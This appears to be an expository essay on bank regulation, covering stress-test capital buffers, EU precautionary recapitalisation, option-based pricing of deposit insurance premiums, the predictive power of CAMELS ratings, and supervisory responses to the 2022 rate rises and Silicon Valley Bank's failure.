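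Banks have complained that the buffer changes too much from year to year and that the Federal Reserve keeps its models secret. Several trade groups sued over the secrecy in December 2024. In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. Suppose a bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its capital ratio fell 3 points in last year's stress test and 5 points in this year's. Under the current rule, its requirement rises by $10 billion at once. With averaging, it would rise by $5 billion this year. The disadvantage is that a bank that has become riskier would have more time before it needed the full amount.

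In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its stress-test models and scenarios for comment before using them. In February 2026 it decided to leave existing capital buffers in place until 2027 while it revised the models, so the 2026 test would not change any bank's requirement. Outsiders can find mistakes in published models, but banks can also use the models to choose assets that look safer in the test than they are. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, opposed the proposal partly for this reason.

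### Precautionary capital in the EU

In the European Union, a stress test can still open access to public capital. Under a 2014 directive, a bank that needs extraordinary public support normally counts as failing, and its shareholders and creditors have to bear losses before the state helps. There is an exception called precautionary recapitalisation, for cases in which a government wants to prevent serious damage to the economy. It has these main conditions:

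- The bank must be solvent.
- The support must be temporary, and it can't cover losses that the bank has already suffered or is likely to suffer soon.
- The amount can't exceed a shortfall shown by a stress test, a review of asset quality or a similar exercise.
- The European Commission must approve it under the rules on state aid, which generally require shareholders and junior bondholders, who rank behind other lenders, to contribute first.

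The exception therefore combines the two American approaches by requiring a bank to be sound today, as in the Capital Purchase Program, and to fall short of capital in a hypothetical crisis.

Monte dei Paschi di Siena, an Italian bank with many bad loans, used the exception in 2017. In the EU-wide stress test of July 2016, its common equity ratio fell from about 12 percent to minus 2.4 percent in the adverse scenario, the worst result among 51 banks. That December, it failed to raise €5 billion privately. The European Central Bank (ECB) put its capital shortfall at €8.8 billion, using a threshold of 8 percent. The stress test had no pass mark, so the choice of threshold strongly affected how much public money the bank could get.

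The Commission approved €5.4 billion of state support in July 2017, after the ECB confirmed the bank was solvent. Shareholders and junior bondholders contributed €4.3 billion. About €1.5 billion of the state's money went to compensate small savers who had bought junior bonds without understanding the risk, which reversed part of the private contribution. The bank also had to sell €26 billion of bad loans.

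It is debatable whether the bank met the conditions. It lost more than €3 billion in each of 2016 and 2017, mainly on bad loans. Nobody can verify the official claim that the private contribution covered the likely losses and the state paid only for the hypothetical ones, because money in a bank isn't tied to particular losses. The support also lasted longer than planned. Italy received 68 percent of the shares and was supposed to sell them by the end of 2021. Instead, it put in another €1.6 billion in 2022, and its stake did not fall below 12 percent until late 2024.

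Two smaller Italian banks, Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza, also asked for precautionary capital. They could not find private investors to cover their expected losses, and in June 2017 the ECB declared them failing. Italy then closed them under national insolvency law, which allowed it to support the sale of their healthy parts to a larger bank, Intesa Sanpaolo. The state paid €4.8 billion in cash and offered guarantees of up to about €12 billion, so refusing the two banks precautionary capital did not save it much money.

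## Do risk-based premiums reduce risk-taking?

A risk-based premium discourages a bank from taking risks only if the premium rises by more than the bank's owners gain from taking those risks with insured deposits. Economists can estimate that gain, and it is often much larger than any premium the FDIC has charged.

### The guarantee as an option

A put option is a right to sell something at a fixed price. If you have the right to sell your house for $500,000, that right is worth nothing if the house's market price is $600,000, and $100,000 if its market price is $400,000. Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, showed that deposit insurance works the same way. When a bank's assets are worth less than its deposits, the shareholders in effect sell the assets to the insurer for the amount of the deposits, and the insurer bears the loss.

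This let Merton value the insurance with the standard formula for pricing options:

P = D × N(−d₂) − V × N(−d₁)

d₁ = (ln(V ÷ D) + σ²T ÷ 2) ÷ (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

- P is the value of the insurance today, and so the fair premium.
- V is the current market value of the bank's assets.
- D is the amount of insured deposits, which earn the risk-free interest rate.
- σ is the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their yearly return.
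- T is the number of years until the insurer checks the bank and covers any shortfall.
- N(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a bank has assets of $100 million and insured deposits of $95 million, and the insurer checks it in one year. With a volatility of 5 percent, d₁ is 1.051 and d₂ is 1.001, so:

P = 95 × 0.158446 − 100 × 0.146660 = 0.386

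At a volatility of 5 percent, the insurance is worth $386,000, or 41 basis points of deposits. At 10 percent, it is worth $1,888,000, or 199 basis points, which is almost five times as much, because the shareholders keep the larger gains and the insurer pays for the larger losses. The next table adds a bank with twice as much capital.

| Fair premium in basis points of deposits | 5% volatility | 10% volatility |
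|---|---|---|
| Capital of 5% of assets | 41 | 199 |
| Capital of 10% of assets | 3 | 79 |

Current US rates for established banks run from 5 to 32 basis points, and the 1993 schedule ran from 23 to 31. The safest bank in the table would overpay even at today's minimum, while the riskiest would pay less than a sixth of the fair price at today's maximum. *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles* likewise finds that fair rates are low for most banks and much higher for a small minority. *Deposit Insurance is Not Fair*, published by the Mercatus Center, estimates that past FDIC rates differed from the fair rate by more than 3 basis points on average, a large error given that the average rate was below 7.

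The owners of the bank with 5 percent capital can raise the value of their insurance by $1.5 million by doubling the volatility of its assets. Even if the FDIC noticed at once and moved the bank from the lowest premium rate to the highest, the bank would pay only $257,000 more a year, leaving the owners with about five-sixths of the gain.

These figures depend on strong assumptions. The insurer has to know the value and volatility of the bank's assets, but most bank loans have no market price. The formula also probably understates how often very bad years occur, since a loan can lose everything but never pays more than the agreed interest. Supervisors can close a bank early, which makes the insurance less valuable, or let an insolvent bank stay open, which makes it more valuable. Owners with a valuable licence also have a reason to avoid failure, which the formula leaves out. *Deposit Insurance,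 Bank Incentives, and the Design of Regulatory Policy* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1998) points out that all the formal analyses rely on highly simplified banks. Economists still use Merton's approach. The Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance*, for instance, applies it to digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value. The exact prices are doubtful, but it is hard to find plausible assumptions under which the fair premium rises as slowly with risk as the actual one.

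### Supervision as part of the price

Banks also accept supervision in exchange for insurance. Buser, Chen and Kane (1981) argued in *Federal Deposit Insurance, Regulatory Policy, and Optimal Bank Capital* that the FDIC deliberately charges less than its insurance is worth so that banks will join. They argued that it makes up the difference with capital requirements and other interference, which burden a bank more as it gets riskier. On this view, the total burden of being insured can rise with a bank's risk even if the premium is flat.

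In the example, the riskiest bank would pay at most $304,000 for insurance worth $1,888,000. To close the $1.6 million gap, supervisors would have to impose other costs on the bank or make the insurance less valuable. They could close much of it by requiring more capital. If shareholders had to replace $5 million of the deposits with their own money, the insurance would be worth about $712,000.

But this only works if supervisors notice the risk and act on it. In the 1980s they often let weak thrifts stay open, so supervision placed little burden on the owners who had the most to gain from gambling. The argument also assumes that banks can decline the insurance. Few US banks could realistically do without it today, so the FDIC has less need to offer them a low price.

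The FDIC had a reason to keep premiums low for weak banks, since high premiums could push them into failure. According to Garnett and colleagues, the agency knew in 1993 that the narrow range of rates would somewhat overcharge safe banks, and it called the schedule a reasonable preliminary step.

### When the bank knows more than the insurer

To charge a fair premium, the insurer has to distinguish the bank with 5 percent volatility from the one with 10 percent. If it can't, it might try to get the banks to reveal the difference. For example, it could offer a low premium to banks that hold a lot of capital and a high premium to banks that hold less, hoping that only safe banks would choose the first option.

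In *Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?*, Chan, Greenbaum and Thakor (1992) concluded that a scheme like this can't work in a competitive, deregulated industry unless deposits are subsidised or the insurer is less averse to risk than anyone else in the economy.

The difficulty is roughly that a risky bank gains by posing as a safe one. It has to hold more capital to do so, but its shareholders don't mind if they earn a fair return on that capital. If a subsidy lets the bank earn a small extra profit on every dollar of insured deposits, holding more capital and fewer deposits means giving up some of that profit. The insurer can then set the terms so that a risky bank prefers to pay the higher premium.

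*Is Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance Possible?* therefore suggests that deregulation and fair pricing conflict. But real banking is less competitive than this theory assumes. Many banks earn more than a normal return, partly because customers rarely move their accounts. Examiners also inspect loan files, and a bank that deceives them can face penalties. The result seems a good reason to doubt that premiums can replace examinations, but less reason to doubt that they can help.

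Even if an insurer measures a bank's risk perfectly, the bank can take more risk after the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the bank pays 41 basis points and then moves into riskier assets. Its owners gain $1.5 million, and the premium they have already paid doesn't affect the decision. If the insurer expects this and charges 199 basis points from the start, the higher premium covers the insurer's costs but doesn't deter the bank, whose owners still gain $1.5 million by taking the risk.

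Prescott (2002), in *Can Risk-Based Deposit Insurance Premiums Control Moral Hazard?*, rejects the common view that such premiums can control moral hazard. He argues that the insurer also needs examinations and payments that depend on outcomes. An insurer can't collect a fine from a bank that has lost everything, so it may have to collect more from a bank whose gamble succeeds. In the earlier example, the gambling bank's loans repaid either $118 million or $78 million, while a careful bank's repaid $102 million. An extra charge of more than $4 million, due only if the loans repaid $118 million, would make the gamble less attractive to the bank's owners than careful lending. But the charge would also punish a bank that had done unusually well through skill.

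Prescott's objection is strongest when a premium lasts a long time and the bank can change its risk quickly. The FDIC recalculates premiums every quarter, so a bank that takes more risk in March may pay more in June. For the example bank, though, moving from the lowest rate to the highest would cost only about $64,000 a quarter. A bank already paying the maximum rate faces no further penalty for taking more risk. *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* (2010) cites a related result by Calem and Rob, who found that a deposit insurance surcharge does not stop banks near insolvency from increasing their risk.

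Nagarajan and Sealey (1998), in *State-Contingent Regulatory Mechanisms and Fairly Priced Deposit Insurance*, are more optimistic about charges set afterwards, according to how the bank performed relative to the market. In their model, such charges can solve the problem of either hidden information or later risk-taking without a subsidy, though they solve both only under certain conditions. Comparing a bank with the market avoids penalizing it for a recession. But a bank that makes the same bad loans as everyone else looks average when the loans fail, so the charge may encourage banks to fail together.

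### Premiums in a recession

Pennacchi (2009), in *Deposit Insurance*, likens a fair premium to the extra interest a bank would pay on uninsured debt. If the government can borrow for five years at 4 percent and a bank pays 6 percent, the fair premium for insuring the bank's debt is 2 percent a year. That is more than six times the highest rate the FDIC charges today.

The 2 percent covers more than the average loss. Bank failures cluster in recessions, when investors are also losing money on everything else, so they demand extra compensation for bearing this risk. Jokivuolle and Pennacchi, writing for VoxEU, put it this way:

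fair premium = chance of failure × loss if the bank fails + charge for recession risk

In a study of contracts that insure corporate debt, covering more than 500 firms from 2002 to 2015, the part of the premium above the average loss was 2.92 times that loss. At that ratio, if a bank costs its insurer an average of 10 basis points a year, the fair premium is about 39 basis points (10 plus 29). Estimates of this ratio for deposit insurance itself range from about 1 to 3.

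Leaving out this charge can reward banks for holding assets that do badly in recessions. Pennacchi describes two banks with the same capital and volatility, one of which holds more of these assets. The assets also earn more on average, so that bank's capital tends to grow faster and its average cost to the insurer is lower. A premium based on average losses would therefore be lower for the bank whose losses are more likely to come in a severe downturn. VoxEU cites two studies as evidence that banks seek out such assets, but both concern rules that tie capital to credit ratings, so they support the point about premiums only by analogy.

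A government may not have to charge as much as private investors would. It can borrow more easily than they can in a recession, and an insurance fund that collected the full charge would tend to grow without limit, as Jokivuolle and Pennacchi acknowledge. But any discount makes insured deposits cheaper than other borrowing, and banks will use more of them.

In practice, premiums tend to move in the wrong direction, because they rise when failures have drained the fund and fall when it is full. In October 2008 the FDIC proposed rates of 12 to 50 basis points. By the end of the year the fund had fallen to 0.40 percent of insured deposits, and in February 2009 the board approved a one-time surcharge of 20 basis points. A bank with $900 million of deposits would have owed $1.8 million. After banks protested, the FDIC offered to halve the surcharge if Congress raised the FDIC's credit line at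 the Treasury from $30 billion to $100 billion.

In a review that followed its options paper of August 2000, the FDIC listed four weaknesses of deposit insurance, including that premiums were highest at the wrong point in the business cycle. The rate cuts it proposed in June 2026, when the fund was unusually full, follow the same pattern.

Dropping the target for the fund wouldn't entirely solve this. If the example bank's assets lost 3 percent of their value, its fair premium would rise from 41 to 114 basis points even if the bank's behaviour didn't change. An insurer could fix each bank's rate for several years so that it didn't jump in a crisis. But according to *Bank Deposit Insurance and Business Cycles*, the average premium would then have to be higher, because the insurer couldn't raise rates when conditions got worse.

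### Banks that fail together

A premium that is fair for one bank on its own can still be too low if many banks fail at once. Healthy banks can bid for the loans of a single failed bank, but when many banks fail, few buyers are left and the insurer gets less for the assets. *Systemic risk and deposit insurance premiums* (Acharya, Santos and Yorulmazer, 2010) analyses ways to include the risk of joint failure in the premium.

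Suppose two banks each have $100 million of deposits and a 2 percent chance of failing in a given year. The insurer loses $10 million if only one fails and $25 million on each if both fail.

| | Chance that a bank fails | Average cost to the insurer per bank | Fair premium, ignoring recession risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The banks fail independently | 2% | $206,000 | 21 basis points |
| The banks always fail together | 2% | $500,000 | 50 basis points |

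An examiner who looked at each bank separately would see no difference between the two cases. An insurer that charged 21 basis points in both would lose money on the second pair and give those banks no reason to hold different assets.

Lee, Lin and Tsai (2015) added the correlation between banks' assets to Merton's model and concluded that a premium based only on the risk of individual failures is too low, and that big banks should pay higher rates than small ones. Richardson and Acharya (2009), in *Government Guarantees*, want premiums to depend on a bank's systemic risk, meaning the danger it poses to the whole financial system, instead of its individual risk. Money and Banking's *Thoughts on Deposit Insurance* quotes their prediction that firms made to pay for guarantees in good times would very likely stop taking unsound risks. That prediction seems too confident, given Prescott's argument.

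Investors appear to expect more government help when banks fail together. Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh (2016), in *Too-Systemic-to-Fail*, compared the cost of options that pay out when individual banks' shares crash with the cost of options on the whole financial sector. During the 2007–2009 crisis, the gap grew to four times its 2003–2007 level. They attribute the surprisingly low price of protection against a sector-wide crash largely to a collective government guarantee. If they are right, a bank that copies its competitors gets this guarantee on top of deposit insurance without paying a premium for it.

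A charge for correlation would be hard to set because the FDIC would have to estimate how likely a bank is to fail at the same time as others, using data from a handful of crises. Two banks with identical ratings and ratios might then pay different rates because of what other banks had bought. Pennacchi quotes the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who doubted that a government could charge banks in Texas more than banks in Idaho without people calling it unfair, even if the risk justified it. A charge for correlation would probably face the same complaint.

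### How banks have responded

The introduction of risk-based premiums in 1993 was a poor test of whether they reduce risk-taking. The riskiest banks paid only 8 basis points more than the safest, or $76,000 a year on $95 million of deposits. Prompt corrective action had also started only weeks earlier, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

Hovakimian and Kane (2000), in *Effectiveness of Capital Regulation at U.S. Commercial Banks, 1985 to 1994*, studied large banks before and after the change. They used share prices and an option model like Merton's to estimate the value of each bank's insurance. Banks with more volatile assets did not hold enough extra capital to keep that value from rising, so they were still shifting risk to the insurer. The 1991 reforms reduced this risk-shifting but did not end it, and the study can't isolate how much of the improvement came from premiums.

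Better evidence comes from a period when premiums changed at different times for different US banks. Shoukry (2024), in *Insurance Pricing, Distortions, and Moral Hazard*, compared similar banks that faced different premium levels and different penalties for being risky. Those with a stronger financial incentive to become safer were more likely to do so. This is probably the most direct evidence that a risk-based premium can affect a bank's risk, because the banks it compared were operating in the same economy. Shoukry also found that banks exploited the differences to avoid paying, much as thrifts did in 1995 when they moved deposits into the cheaper fund.

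Banks have also responded to changes in what the FDIC charges for. From April 2011 the premium applied to nearly all of a bank's borrowing, including overnight loans from other institutions. The Federal Reserve was then paying 25 basis points on money that banks deposited with it, so a bank that borrowed at 14 basis points could earn 11 by depositing the money there. A new premium of 5 basis points would have taken almost half of that profit. Most US branches of foreign banks have no FDIC insurance and so didn't pay the premium. Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013) found in *The 2011 FDIC Assessment on Banks' Managed Liabilities* that short-term interest rates fell and that some of this business moved to those branches.

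So a few basis points can change a bank's behaviour when its profit margin is equally small. But the banks were responding to a charge on borrowing, and some of the borrowing moved to institutions that didn't pay it. This is weak evidence about whether a bank would give up a risky loan that earns several percentage points more than a safe one.

The years of free insurance provide similar but weaker evidence. Pennacchi reports that money market accounts at insured banks grew by 16.4 percent a year from the end of 1999 to the end of 2004, while the assets of retail money market funds, which had no deposit insurance, shrank by 3 percent a year. The zero premium gave brokerage firms a reason to move customers' cash into banks, but a 1999 law had also just made it easier for those firms to own banks.

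Comparisons between countries are broader and harder to interpret. Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven (2003), in *How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting*, applied the option method to banks in 56 countries during the 1990s. They found that banks tended to shift more risk to the insurer under explicit deposit insurance, but that the increase was smaller where the insurance came with coverage limits, losses shared with depositors or risk-sensitive premiums. A country that adopts such premiums may also have more capable supervisors, so the premiums may not explain the whole difference.

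*Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* also cites a historical comparison of Canada and the United States by Hendrickson and Nichols, who concluded that deposit insurance increases risk-taking. Their finding is about having insurance at all, so it doesn't show whether a better premium would have reduced that risk-taking.

### Whether fewer banks fail

None of these studies shows that risk-based premiums reduce the number of bank failures. Comparing premiums and failures over time can't show whether premiums work, because failures themselves raise premiums. Few US banks failed between 1996 and 2006, when almost all of them paid nothing. Many failed from 2008 to 2012, when premiums were much higher because the failures had drained the insurance fund.

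A modest benefit would also be hard to detect. If risk-based premiums cut the annual chance of failure from 0.4 to 0.3 percent in a system of 4,000 banks, 12 banks would fail in an average year instead of 16. More than 150 US banks failed in 2010, so one crisis could easily hide the effect of decades of better pricing.

There is some reason to think that more careful lending would lead to fewer bank failures. *Bank Failures* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) reviews the historical evidence and concludes that failures almost always involve poor fundamentals, whether or not depositors run. Creditors usually recover little, which suggests that most failed banks that suffered runs were probably insolvent anyway. Examiners who reviewed failed banks also mainly blamed bad assets and insolvency. A premium that discouraged bad loans would therefore address the usual cause of failure, but it would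 have to discourage them years before they went wrong.

The loan mix index in the small-bank formula does this to some extent, because it raises the premium well before any borrower defaults. But if the $1 billion bank from the premium example moved $100 million from home mortgages to construction loans paying one percentage point more in interest, it would still earn about $720,000 more a year after the higher premium, until the losses began.

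## How well do the ratings warn of failure?

Premiums and the gates to public loans both rely on examiners' ratings, so they can only work well if the ratings pick out the banks that later fail. The ratings usually do this in the last year before a failure, but a few ratios from a bank's accounts predict failure better several years ahead. Examiners were also slow in 2022 to lower banks' ratings for the risks that brought down Silicon Valley Bank (SVB).

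### How fast a rating goes stale

Cole and Gunther (1995), in *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life*, tested how long a rating stays useful. They compared the ratings that 9,880 US banks held at the end of 1987 with the 244 failures among those banks between April 1988 and March 1990. As a benchmark, they built a statistical model from seven figures in banks' accounts, such as equity, overdue loans and net income. They fitted the model to earlier failures, so it used no information about the failures it was predicting.

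They then ranked the banks twice, by rating and by the model, and counted how many of the failed banks were in the worst 10 percent of each list. Picking 10 percent of the banks at random would catch about 10 percent of the failures.

| Date of the data behind the rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
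| Third or fourth quarter of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date (all banks) | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

In Cole and Gunther's comparison, ratings up to two quarters old predicted failure about as well as the model did. When they included older ratings, the model was clearly better.

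The test is a little unfair to the examiners. A rating summarises a bank's condition and isn't meant to forecast failure. It has only five grades, so Cole and Gunther had to rank the banks within each grade by their average component score. The model also benefits from examinations, because examiners make banks write off bad loans, which corrects the accounts the model uses. So the results don't show that a regulator could stop examining banks and rely on their accounts alone.

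In the late 1980s, many banks went years without an examination. The 1991 law no longer allows such long gaps, but the median time between examinations from 2000 to 2023 was 448 days. If ratings still go out of date after six months, a typical rating is out of date for about 60 percent of the time it is in use. The ratings that supervisors used to select banks for public capital in 2008 were about nine months old on average.

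### One year ahead and five years ahead

*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) uses confidential records of more than 200,000 examinations from 2000 to 2023. About 550 of the roughly 10,000 banks in the data failed. In the final year before failure, 70 percent of the failing banks' ratings were 5 and only 7 percent were 1 or 2. Over the five years before failure, though, 52 percent were 1 or 2.

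The comparison of ratings with accounts uses a standard measure of accuracy, which is the chance that a method ranks a bank that will fail as riskier than one that won't, when both are picked at random. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. The figures below come from predictions that used only data available at the time.

| When the bank fails | Rating alone | Loan growth alone | Several measures from the accounts | Accounts and rating together |
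|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 year | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| In 2 to 3 years | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| In 4 to 5 years | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

A bank's loan growth predicts failure four to five years ahead better than the examiner's rating does. Banks that grow very fast often lend to people who can't repay, but the losses take years to appear. From 2000 to 2007, credit grew unusually fast, while the share of banks rated 3 or worse stayed low. Correia and colleagues suggest that supervisors may overlook such risks, as investors do. Supervisors may also hesitate to restrain a profitable, growing bank, since doing so would be costly and unpopular if the bank turned out to be sound.

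The age of the ratings doesn't seem to explain their weakness at long horizons, because Correia and colleagues found much the same pattern using only data from examination dates, when the ratings were new.

The one-year result also needs some caution because supervisors decide when to close a bank, so an examiner who gives a 5 is partly predicting what his own agency will do. The accounts aren't independent of supervision either. In a quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30 percent chance of revising its reported equity downwards and a 2 percent chance of revising it upwards. These corrections made little difference to the predictions. A simpler model that leaves out loan growth scored 0.933 at one year with the corrections and 0.929 without them. But banks might file less accurate accounts if they didn't expect an examiner to check them.

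The FFIEC's 2026 notice in the Federal Register cites *Supervising Failing Banks* as evidence that ratings have been more informative about failure than balance-sheet figures alone. That is true of predictions one year ahead but false of predictions two to five years ahead. The notice also cites Berger, Davies and Flannery's 1998 comparison of supervisors' and investors' assessments to support the view that ratings help managers understand their own bank's condition.

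Adding ratings to the accounts still raises the score at the middle horizon, from 0.83 to 0.86. This supports the FDIC's choice to use both in its premium formula for small banks, though it gives less support to the formula's weights. Loan growth is a strong early warning, but a bank whose assets grow by 20 percent in a year instead of 10 pays only 0.6 basis points more.

A gate also needs a cutoff, so ranking banks well isn't enough. About 6 percent of banks rated 4 fail within the next three years, compared with about 30 percent of banks rated 5. A rule that generally denies primary credit to banks rated 4 therefore mostly affects banks that survive. Some of them survive because supervisors step in, so a rating of 4 isn't necessarily wrong, but it is a poor basis for assuming that a bank will fail.

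### Different examiners, different ratings

Federal and state examiners take turns at many state-chartered banks, so researchers can compare the ratings the two give the same bank. Correia and colleagues report that a 2014 study by Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi found federal examiners systematically tougher. The timetable is mostly fixed in advance, so it is hard to attribute the gap to federal examiners visiting when banks were in worse shape.

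When ratings act as a gate, this makes a bank's access to support depend partly on which examiner's turn it is. In the earlier premium example, a bank whose ratings all went from 2 to 3 paid $171,000 more a year. If one examiner would have given it 2s and the other 3s, whether it had to pay that extra amount would depend on which of them examined it.

Correia and colleagues used the same timetable to study the effect of strict supervision in the financial crisis. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, some banks were due for a federal examination and others for a state one. The two groups looked alike beforehand. Supervisors then became so busy that they mostly concentrated on banks they already knew to be in trouble, so the first examination had lasting effects:

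- Banks under stricter supervision recognised more losses and paid out less in dividends.
- Their chance of failing during the crisis was 3.2 percentage points higher, in a sample where 3.4 percent of banks failed.
- When they did fail, supervisors closed them about a year sooner, and the FDIC's losses were lower by about 9 percent of the bank's assets. The average loss was 23 percent.
- They also lent less, even in categories where few borrowers defaulted.

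The lower losses suggest that lenient examiners let some doomed banks keep operating. But strict supervisors probably also closed some banks that were in better condition and would have cost less to close anyway. The study covers state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so it provides little evidence about the largest ones.

The gap between federal and state examiners may not be permanent. Gopalan and Granja (2024), in *How (in)effective was bank supervision during the 2022 Monetary Tightening?*, found that state agencies were as strict as federal ones in 2022. Individual examiners differ too. Tomy (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks & Bank Supervision as Information Production*, asks how to measure their discretion and what its consequences are. Some of this discretion is useful. According to a summary of *Bank Supervision as Information Production* in Columbia SIPA's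 *Supervision Matters* (2026), ratings mostly reflect public data, but examiners add information outsiders don't have, particularly when they work on site or nearby.

### The management score

Good evidence on the management score is surprisingly hard to find, given how much regulators and banks argue about it. *The Contribution of On‐Site Examination Ratings to an Empirical Model* finds that the composite rating and the component scores both help explain when a bank fails. It also finds that a downgrade raises the estimated risk of failure more if the bank's rating was already weak.

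Other findings are less favourable to the management score. In the data of Correia and colleagues, all six scores worsen as a bank approaches failure, but those for capital, asset quality and earnings worsen most often. Cole and Gunther's model had no measure of management, yet it predicted failure about as well as fresh ratings did. This could be because bad management shows up in the accounts soon enough, or because examiners found it and made the bank correct its accounts.

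A better test would compare banks with similar accounts and identical scores for everything except management, and see which failed three to five years later. *Supervising Failing Banks* tests the composite rating, so it doesn't isolate the management score. Until someone runs the comparison, the claim that the management score gives early warning, which Rossi and others have made against the 2026 proposal, is plausible but not well established. The same is true of the claim that examiners give the score too much weight.

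### The interest rate rises of 2022

When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. A bank with many long-term bonds and mortgages can then lose a large part of its real capital even if every borrower pays on time. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, and Gopalan and Granja used confidential ratings to study how examiners responded.

Before interest rates rose, examiners lowered the score for sensitivity to market risk at about 6 percent of the banks they inspected, whether or not the bank was heavily exposed to rate changes. Afterwards, they lowered it at 16 percent of the most exposed fifth of banks and 8 percent of the least exposed fifth. They were less likely to downgrade banks that made heavy use of derivatives, which can protect against rate changes. Examiners therefore seem to have understood the risk, but they did not start acting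 on it until the second quarter of 2022, after most banks had already disclosed large losses on their bonds.

They also missed other parts of the problem:

- **Uninsured deposits.** Banks that relied heavily on them were not significantly more likely to be downgraded in 2021 and 2022. Some of these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large response.
- **Losses outside the balance sheet.** A bank can classify a bond as "available for sale", in which case the balance sheet shows its market value, or as "held to maturity", in which case the loss appears only in the notes to the accounts. Examiners downgraded banks for the first kind of loss from the second quarter of 2022, but for the second kind only in the first quarter of 2023, when SVB failed.
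- **The composite rating.** It did not respond significantly to interest rate exposure, and neither did the management score.

The last of these matters most for access to state support, because access to the discount window depends on the composite rating. An examiner could recognise the danger, lower one or two component scores, and leave the bank's access to public loans unchanged.

Downgraded banks later held fewer long-term bonds and more cash, although they might have done so anyway. These changes were modest, a point also made in slides from a conference discussion published by Columbia SIPA (2025). Gopalan and Granja estimate that if examiners had begun downgrading banks two quarters earlier, losses on bonds would have been $9.44 billion smaller by the end of 2022. That is about 1 percent of those banks' main regulatory capital, so earlier downgrades would have helped little unless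 supervisors had also forced the banks to act.

### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021, to more than $200 billion, as its customers deposited the money they had raised. SVB put much of this money into long-term bonds. More than 90 percent of its deposits were uninsured, and many of the depositors knew each other or had the same investors. SVB was therefore an extreme case of the two risks that examiners were slow to recognise, interest-rate risk and the risk of a run by uninsured depositors.

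The Federal Reserve and California supervised Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). The Federal Reserve's *Silicon Valley Bank Review Supervisory Materials* include five annual examination reports, dated from March 2017 to May 2021. SVB had a composite rating of 2 throughout its period of rapid growth, and supervisors did not downgrade it to 3 until August 2022. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that supervisors failed to adapt to the bank's size and to scrutinise the risk that rising rates posed to its bonds, according to ABA Banking Journal.

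*Supervising Failing Banks* describes SVB as a bank rated 2. Supervisors had downgraded it by the time it failed, but only seven months earlier.

Examiners had found many problems at SVB. The Federal Reserve issued 54 supervisory findings to the group from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open at the end of 2022. News Sniffer's *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*, a copy of a press report, says the number of open findings was about three times that at comparable banks, and that supervisors gave SVB's managers long deadlines to fix the problems.

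With the 2022 downgrade, the San Francisco Fed said it intended to start an informal enforcement action, a private agreement on how SVB would correct its management and liquidity problems. Staff began work on the action in late August but kept it open to add the results of further examinations, and they had not finished it when the bank failed. According to American Banker, the GAO found that examiners had generally accepted the bank's own plans for correcting its deficiencies.

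SVB still counted as well capitalised, because the rules excluded its bond losses. On March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold about $21 billion of bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise new capital. Customers withdrew about $42 billion the next day. The bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on March 10, but California closed it that morning.

The gates had hardly affected SVB before then. With a composite of 3 and enough reported capital, it could still expect to use primary credit and take brokered deposits. The downgrade made it harder for SVB to expand, but most of the damage had been done by August 2022. The downgrade could also have raised SVB's premium. In the earlier example of a large bank, downgrading all six scores from 2 to 3 added 2.9 basis points. On a $190 billion assessment base, about the size of SVB's, that is $55 million a year, compared with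 SVB's $17.7 billion of unrecorded losses on bonds.

Signature Bank in New York also depended heavily on uninsured deposits, and its customers began withdrawing them on the day SVB failed. New York closed it on March 12. The FDIC was its main federal supervisor. According to News Sniffer, Signature's examiners were also late with their reports and did not get the managers to fix known problems, though an insurer might be expected to act faster than other supervisors.

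The FDIC also did not include SVB, Signature or First Republic among the 39 problem banks it counted at the end of 2022, as the American Banker opinion piece *If we had SLEMAC supervisors they might have saved Silicon Valley Bank* points out. The piece argues that regulators should publish CAMELS ratings so that depositors and investors can respond. Had regulators done so, depositors and investors would have seen a rating of 3 for SVB and 2 for First Republic.

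### Who got help, and who paid

On March 12 the Treasury Secretary invoked the systemic risk exception for SVB and Signature, and every depositor at both banks got all their money. The exception depends on the danger to the financial system, so the examiners' ratings of the two banks made no difference.

Uninsured depositors were already used to being protected. According to FDIC figures reproduced by Correia and colleagues, depositors lost money in 43 percent of bank failures from 1992 to 2007, but only 6 percent from 2008 to 2022. The FDIC usually sold the failed bank to another bank that took over all its deposits. The exception protected depositors in a case where no buyer had come forward in time.

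The Federal Reserve also created the Bank Term Funding Program, which offered banks loans of up to a year. Ratings did matter here, because a bank had to be eligible for primary credit. But the programme valued bonds at face value instead of market price. A bank could borrow $10 billion against bonds with a face value of $10 billion, even if they would sell for only $8.5 billion. An ordinary lender would have offered less than $8.5 billion.

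The programme was therefore most valuable to banks with the largest losses on their bonds. The rating requirement did little to exclude them, since composite ratings had not responded to interest rate risk. That may have been fortunate during a run, because if examiners had downgraded the most exposed banks to 4 in 2022, many of the banks that needed the programme would have been ineligible, and the Federal Reserve would probably have had to change the terms.

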